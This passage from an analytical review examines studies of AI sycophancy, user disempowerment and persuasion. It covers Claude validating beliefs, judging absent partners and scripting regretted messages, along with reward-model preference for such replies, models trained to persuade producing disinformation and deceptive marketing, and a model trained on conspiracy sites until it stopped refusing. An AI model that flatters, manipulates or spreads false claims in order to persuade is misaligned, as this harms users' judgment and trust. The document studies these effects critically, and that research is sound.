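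For value judgments, Claude usually judged someone who wasn't in the conversation. Users asked whether they had been wrong or whether a partner loved them, and Claude called the partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes told the user to leave. For actions, Claude usually wrote a complete script. One group of users had it write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending them.

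In most of these cases, users asked for the responses they received. Anthropic concludes that people gave up their judgment voluntarily and that Claude went along, and warns that reducing sycophancy alone won't solve the problem. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't harmful in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. By their definition, the same script could be a convenience or a distortion, depending on whether it expresses the user's feelings or replaces them.

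Their scale groups cases where the assistant validates a delusion with cases where the user asks for a firm opinion on a painful decision. Informed judges would reject validating the delusion but might well disagree about giving the opinion, so the scale doesn't measure manipulation. An assistant that declines to give an opinion may protect the user's independence, or it may withhold help the user sensibly asked for.

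### How users rated the flagged conversations

The researchers took the ratings from a separate set of 563,612 conversations in which users pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential, for all three kinds. This held in every subject area, so the pattern doesn't arise just because people rate personal conversations more favorably than conversations about broken code.

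This is the closest evidence from real use for the claim that people reward influence they might later regret. However, the study shows the gap in ratings in a chart without stating its size in the text, and part of the gap could come from timing. Positive ratings and flagged conversations both became more common over the period. Positive ratings averaged about 77% up to April 2025 and 83% afterwards. Suppose 2% of conversations were flagged in the earlier months and 4% in the later ones, and users rated flagged conversations the same as others from the same months. Pooling all the months would still give flagged conversations 81% positive ratings, compared with 80% for the whole set. Comparing ratings within each month would remove this effect.

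A second difficulty is that few users rate their conversations. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, in flagged and ordinary conversations alike. If 2% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users rate ordinary conversations, 75% of those ratings are positive. Flagged conversations are often emotional, so suppose 3% of satisfied users rate them, but still only 1% of dissatisfied users. Then 82% of ratings are positive, even though users are equally satisfied. Asking a random sample of users for ratings would show how much of the gap this explains.

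Users also rate a reply without seeing an alternative. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a scripted message might have preferred a reply that helped them find their own words. A rating can reflect the whole conversation, so the user may have been thanking Claude for something other than the reply that Opus flagged.

A thumbs-up also doesn't show what the user knew. One user may willingly hand over a decision knowing that Claude has heard only one side, while another may believe that Claude has reliably diagnosed their partner. Better information could change the second user's rating but perhaps not the first's, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer. Collecting a second rating after users learn what the assistant didn't know, and comparing it with a control group's, would help distinguish these cases.

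### When the conversation shows harm

In some conversations, users revealed that they had already adopted a false belief or done something they regretted. The researchers call this actualized disempowerment. In the December sample, they found actualized distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no actualized distortion of value judgments.

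The regrets mostly concern messages to partners, former partners and relatives that Claude had written or coached users to write. After sending them, users came back to report that they had been blocked or rejected, or that the quarrel had got worse. Some wrote "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me", and others wished they had trusted their own intuition.

In these cases, people rejected the messages on reflection after ordinary use, with real relationships at stake, whereas participants in the simulated shop could return a television with a click. The cases don't all look like rater error. A person who writes "it wasn't me" may be complaining that the message sounded false, which no fact-check would have revealed. But most had also just learned that the message had failed. Someone who sent a message that sounded just as unlike them and got a warm reply would have less reason to complain,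 so these cases can't show how often people regret letting Claude write for them. The count probably understates the number of regrets, since many people would never return to tell Claude.

According to Anthropic's summary, users rate these conversations favorably at the time but poorly once they have acted on them. The instructions for identifying harm explain much of this pattern.

| Kind of actualized harm | What the user had to express | Positive ratings |
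|---|---|---|
| False belief | New or deeper conviction, action based on the belief, or regret | Above the baseline |
| Value judgment | Adopting a value because of Claude and later disowning it | Well below the baseline |
| Action | Acting because of Claude and then regretting it or feeling it was not their own choice | Well below the baseline |

People who had just expressed regret were bound to give poor ratings. The researchers acknowledge that their markers of harm to values and actions often include regret, and that this explains the lower ratings. One marker of false beliefs was praise such as "thanks for opening my eyes", which would similarly favor high ratings. A fairer test would identify everyone who sent a message that Claude wrote, whether or not they regretted it, and compare their ratings before and after. The result for value judgments is especially uncertain because the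 researchers could not find a clear positive example to check that classifier against.

The high ratings for false beliefs point to a limit of hindsight feedback. Most of these users still believed what Claude had confirmed, even though some had ended relationships or lost money over it. Time alone doesn't correct such ratings, because someone who believes in a conspiracy may take each new misfortune as further proof, whereas a shopper who receives a television without 8K can see that the assistant was wrong.

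### A rise with several possible causes

In the same feedback data, moderate or severe potential became more common between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, with the sharpest rise around June 2025. The share of flagged conversations stayed below 10%. Actualized distortion of beliefs rose to about 1% of rated conversations in August, then fell part of the way back.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute it to the models, because the increase was gradual over several months, with no jump at the release. The mix of subjects also shifted toward personal matters, but this does not fully explain the rise, because the rates rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or a more vulnerable group may have begun leaving ratings.

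Better models could produce such a rise by themselves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are flagged, and 300 others are complaints about failed code. If a new model fixes the code, those 300 complaints disappear, and the flagged share rises from 2% to 2.9% without any change in how Claude gives personal advice. Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour had been declining across generations of its models. If so, preference training that increasingly favours flattery is an unlikely explanation for the trend, although sycophancy tests can miss what happens in a long emotional conversation.

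### Whether a reward model favours these replies

Ratings affect later models only if a developer trains on them, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-4o. The Claude study doesn't establish that the ratings it analysed changed any model. Sharma and colleagues instead tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) would reward the same kind of reply.

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message likely to draw a disempowering reply, such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to validate everything and give orders, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that most often led to disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each without those instructions, and Opus 4.5 judged which replies supported disempowerment.

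The preference model was about the size of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It picked the best reply from increasingly large sets of drafts, up to all 32. Two artificial judges showed the highest and lowest possible rates of disempowering choices. The first always chose a disempowering reply if there was one, and the second did so only if there was no alternative. If half of all drafts were disempowering, the first judge would choose such a reply from eight drafts about 99.6% of the time, and the second about 0.4%.

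As the number of drafts grew, the share of disempowering replies among the real preference model's choices didn't change substantially. The model therefore didn't show the strong preference that the raw thumbs ratings seem to show, but it also gave little protection against such replies. This result is an average, which can hide prompts on which the model strongly favoured one kind of reply, as Shapira and colleagues found with agreement.

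In the GPT-4o calculation, the primary reward penalised flattery, so the thumbs signal needed a weight above one third before flattery gained an advantage. If the primary reward were neutral towards flattery, any positive weight on a signal that favours flattery would give it an advantage.

The test was limited because its prompts were artificial and because choosing among drafts is not the same as training. Sonnet 4.5 had also already been through preference training, so the test could not show whether that training had made such replies more or less common. The judging was noisy too. Opus sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, or on two replies with identical advice because one added "but you know best".

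Some of the study's examples are among the closest to borderline in these experiments. In one, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due at five writes, "just decide for me i cant think straight". One reply tells them to stop, eat whatever is nearest and then work for 45 minutes. The other also suggests eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. Opus classified the first reply as disempowering and the second as not. The preference model scored the first 0.84 and the second −0.14. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would give the first reply about a 73% chance of being preferred.

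The user asked for a decision, got sensible advice and could ignore it, and no hidden fact distinguishes the two replies. Some careful readers would call the first reply kind and the second slightly evasive, while others would worry about someone who asks for such orders every day. The researchers chose this example because the preference model favoured the disempowering reply, so the example can't show a general trend.

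## Measured persuasiveness, and whether preference training raises it

Ratings from ChatGPT and Claude.ai users show which replies people liked, but not whether those replies changed anyone's mind. Some experiments have measured this directly by recording people's opinions before and after a conversation with a model. They leave little doubt that current models persuade well and that developers can train them to persuade better. It is much less clear whether ordinary preference training, which rewards approval, makes models more persuasive as a side effect. Only that side effect would bear directly on drift.

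The persuasion experiments mostly measured changes in belief, which are not by themselves evidence of manipulation. Someone who learns that a planned bypass would cut through a nature reserve may turn against it for a good reason, and a manipulative appeal may not change anyone's mind. Akbulut and colleagues measured changes in belief but also counted manipulative cues.

### How far conversations move opinions

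The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), consisted of three experiments with UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Its headline total of 76,977 participants includes repeat counts of people who took part more than once. The manuscript accepted by *Science* gives 42,357 unique people.

Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, then discussed the issue with one of 19 models. The model had instructions to argue for a position from a politically balanced set of 707. The conversations averaged about seven exchanges and nine minutes, and afterward the participant rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

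A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about nine points in the first experiment, compared with six for a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers tuned all the models in the same way, larger ones were more persuasive, gaining 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Size had no reliable effect among models that developers had tuned by their own methods. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told to "Be as persuasive as you can".

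A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with skilled human persuaders who competed for cash prizes. The debaters among them, including four world champions, also chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research on them.

| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
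|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 to 14 |

The advantage also extended to a small real decision. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a conversation with Claude raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. But the study didn't test versions of these models from before preference training, so it can't show what that training contributed to their success.

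### Two ways to train for persuasion

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion training on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. One was imitation, in which they trained the models to write replies like those in about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment.

The other used a reward model. The researchers took 56,283 conversations in which they had measured the change in opinion, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict that change from the conversation up to any point. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest predicted effect. This method leaves the persuading model unchanged, as does selecting among drafts in several of the sycophancy studies.

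Selecting replies with the reward model added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. It raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Imitation added only 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. One possible reason is that some dialogues succeed because the participant was easy to persuade, and copying the model's replies from them teaches nothing useful. The reward model avoids part of this problem by comparing different replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation.

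The reward model helped much less with models that developers had already tuned. Averaged over GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, it added 0.6 points to an effect of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models write more uniform drafts, so the reward model has less to choose from. This is consistent with the proof by Shapira and colleagues that selection can only amplify differences that already exist.

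### Belief change and approval are different rewards

A reward for changing the user's opinion can conflict with a reward for pleasing a rater. Suppose a user who opposes a congestion charge asks about it, and the starting model gives three kinds of reply. The scores in the table are invented, and the other figures follow from the formula for ideal training with an optimization pressure of β = 2. Every ten points of opinion change earn one point of reward.

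| Reply | Approval score | Opinion change | Share before training | After training on approval | After training on opinion change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 1 | 0 | 30% | 57% | 6% |
| Gives facts in favour of the charge | 0.5 | 10 | 60% | 42% | 91% |
| Scolds the user | −1 | 2 | 10% | under 1% | 3% |

Before training, the average reply moves the user 6.2 points toward the charge. Training on approval lowers this to 4.2, because agreeing with users pleases them but doesn't persuade them of anything new. Training on opinion change raises it to 9.1. So the sycophancy that preference training sometimes increases could make a model worse at changing minds, though it may entrench opinions the user already holds.

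But the same reply can also score well on both rewards. If the user has no view on the congestion charge, a detailed answer may be both more satisfying and more persuasive than a vague one. The 2026 experiments provide some evidence of this overlap. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it became 4.2 points less persuasive, and participants also enjoyed the conversation less and felt they had learned less. A reward model that favours full, informative answers could therefore make a model more persuasive without anybody intending it.

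Some rewards combine approval and persuasion. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimized models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The last figure is a relative increase, so it may reflect a low starting rate.

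These increases occurred even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. But an instruction is a weaker restraint than a penalty during training. Disinformation is also a clear violation, so the result looks more like the shopping assistant's invented features than a shift into unclear cases.

### Comparisons of developers' ordinary post-training

Comparisons between a few pairs of models in the 2025 experiments come close to a test of ordinary preference training, though the experiments were not designed for that. The figures below come from the supplement to the accepted manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues. The two models in each pair share a base model or are roughly the same size.

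| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| One base model, tuned by the researchers or by its developer | Qwen1.5-72B, researchers' tuning: 6.3 points | Qwen1.5-72B, developer's chat version: 8.7 |
| Two dated versions of one assistant | GPT-4o, August 2024: 8.6 | GPT-4o, March 2025: 11.8 |
| Different base models with similar estimated computing power | Llama 3.1 405B, researchers' tuning: 8.7 | GPT-4o, August 2024: 8.4 |

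The Qwen pair gives the cleanest comparison because both models started from the same base. The researchers tuned theirs to imitate 100,000 ordinary conversations, with no preference training. The developer's version was 2.4 points more persuasive, and the 95% intervals of the two estimates don't overlap. A gain of that size would take more than twenty times the computing power, based on the trend for models the researchers tuned. The researchers' version wasn't unusually weak, since the same trend predicts about 6.1 points for a model of its size.

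Some part of the developer's post-training therefore seems to have made the model more persuasive, but not necessarily the preference training. The two versions share a base model but differ in all the training that followed. The developer may have used more and better examples for imitation, and a model that follows instructions more reliably will also follow an instruction to persuade more reliably.

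The GPT-4o pair has received more attention. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the two versions as equal in scale and different only in post-training. Across all conditions in the third experiment, the newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger difference than the researchers' trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The share of its claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate was 12.5 points lower.

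According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between replies, so preference training may have contributed. But developers disclose little about their methods, and an update may also bring newer data, longer answers or better instruction-following. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain the gain, because the March version came out a month before it. The newer version's lead was largest when the prompt asked for facts. It then made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. This pattern suggests that the model responded more fully to the request, and doesn't indicate that users' ratings had trained it to apply pressure.

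The comparison between Llama and GPT-4o suggests that more post-training doesn't always make a model more persuasive. GPT-4o had a commercial developer's full post-training and the Llama model had only the researchers' imitation stage, yet their effects were almost the same. In the second experiment the order reversed, with 8.1 points for Llama and 8.4 for GPT-4o. This isn't a controlled test, because the base models differ and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Still, if ordinary post-training reliably produced strong persuaders, GPT-4o should have had a clearer lead.

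All these models were instructed to persuade, so the results measure how well a model persuades on request, not whether it drifts toward persuasion when a user only wants advice. Preference training could make a model better at persuading without making it more inclined to push people, or could make it pushier but less convincing.

A direct test would compare one model before and after preference training on approval, without instructing either version to persuade. Participants might ask for advice on a real decision they faced, and informed judges could assess the replies for unfair influence. Model families such as Tülu 3, which Yao and colleagues examined at successive training stages, would be suitable.

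### Before and after a preference-optimization stage

One recent experiment compares a model before and after preference training, though that training did not reward approval. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive text until the researchers trained it on pages from conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they applied identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, using pairs of stronger and weaker arguments.

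The 835 participants, all in the US, each read texts on ten political questions, such as whether Puerto Rico should become a state. A model had adapted the texts to the reader's background and values, except in the neutral group. The outcome is the average change in agreement on the study's rating scale.

| Source of the text | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
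| Model after conspiracy training | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same model after imitation of persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same model after IPO as well | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Imitation increased persuasiveness by 0.30 standard deviations. IPO added another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the groups were small, and a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval for IPO's effect of about −0.18 to +0.24, so IPO's effect could be almost as large as imitation's. Dalmiere and colleagues warn that they have not shown the versions with and without IPO to be equivalent.

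In any case, the study provides little evidence about ordinary preference training. The researchers used IPO, a preference-optimization method, to train for persuasion, ranking the arguments in each pair by how far they had moved readers' opinions in an earlier Anthropic dataset, not by how much readers liked them. The pairs also came from the same dataset as the imitation examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from IPO. When the researchers chose their training settings, they had another model check whether the output was coherent, not whether it was persuasive.

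Imitation worked here and the comparative signal failed, the reverse of what happened in the 2025 experiments on UK politics. The models' starting points may explain part of the difference. The model here had just been trained on conspiracy websites, so it had a lot to learn from well-made arguments, whereas the models in the UK experiments could already hold a competent conversation.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the results. GPT-4's personalized arguments were no more persuasive than neutral text, although single messages from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 moved British participants by six or seven points out of 100. The measure may have been too insensitive, or the GPT-4 texts unusually weak. In a supplementary analysis, the IPO model scored well below the imitation model for readers with typical starting opinions. This is hard to reconcile with the nearly equal group averages and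 could be due to mislabelled groups. The researchers also did not preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight.

### What changes people's minds

If preference training does make models more persuasive, whether that counts as drift toward borderline persuasion depends on how they persuade. The evidence mostly points to how much information they give. Across the eight kinds of instruction in their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasiveness. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness among all their conditions.

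Tailoring contributed much less. Giving models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age and party, added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Two techniques with a strong reputation among campaigners, moral reframing (connecting a policy to the listener's values) and deep canvassing (first drawing out the listener's views at length), did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive.

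In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of information by restricting the AI to the debaters' pace. The unrestricted model wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When its messages were limited to about 55 words and arrived after a minute and a half, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared.

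This restriction changed length, speed and information together, so we can't conclude from it that the claims themselves persuaded people. In a statistical comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. But people may treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, or a longer list may be more likely to contain an argument that suits them.

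Neither set of experiments measured pressure well. After the conversations about donations, participants rated the AI higher than the fundraisers on techniques such as escalating commitments and evoking regret. But they rated it higher on all 14 items, including those about facts, and the researchers think a general sense of having been convinced may explain this.

Presenting information quickly also raises a question of fairness. Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes is more than two a minute, too many for anyone to check. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, quick messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. Even if every claim were true and relevant, one careful observer could call the conversation rational persuasion because it consists of evidence, while another could object that its speed prevented the listener from reasoning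 about that evidence. This would be a plausible case of borderline persuasion, but neither study asked judges about it.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the claims are false. In the 2025 experiments, a model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower the share of claims rated more accurate than not.

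| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues, Llama models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to invent information, Llama 405B | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

When prompted for facts, the March version of GPT-4o made many more claims, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Its listeners therefore heard a larger number of both accurate and inaccurate claims. At those rates, going from 10 claims to 25 would raise the number of accurate claims from about 8 to 15 and the number of inaccurate ones from about 2 to 10.

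Making claims false does not seem to make them more persuasive. The Llama model told to invent information made more false claims than the same model told to use facts, but it wasn't more persuasive. The instruction to invent lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so this comparison was a weak test of lying's effect on persuasion. Inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. In the 2026 data, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

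If false claims are mainly a by-product of making many claims, a developer could penalise them without making the model much less persuasive. The model could replace them with true claims that all favour one side. That would fit boundary-seeking, but neither set of experiments included such a penalty.

### What participants thought afterwards

Participants mostly didn't recognise false claims, so they had little chance to object to them. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. A rater in that position would make the ordinary error of rewarding false claims along with true ones.

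No published result from these experiments shows whether people objected once they knew more. In the 2025 experiments, participants gave their final opinions before the debrief, and the researchers did not ask again right after it. Dalmiere and colleagues also debriefed their participants fully but report no later opinions. In the 2026 experiments, participants did not know during the conversation whether their partner was a person or an AI, and the researchers never asked them to guess.

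Follow-up surveys provide only indirect evidence of whether people accept the persuasion on reflection. One month after the first experiment in 2025, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, even though participants had been debriefed. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people from their three experiments on political opinions, a median of ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither decline shows that people rejected the arguments on reflection, since people also forget arguments and hear new ones. The remaining effect doesn't show that they accepted the arguments after careful thought either, because many may still have believed false claims.

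A better test would give people facts after the conversation, without the kind of verdict on the model's tactics that Smith and colleagues' interface gave. One group would learn which claims were false, another only that the model had instructions to argue for one side, and a control group nothing new. All three would then give their opinions again and say whether they thought the conversation was fair. If people who had heard only accurate claims disagreed about its fairness after learning of the instructions, better fact-checking would not settle whether it was fair.
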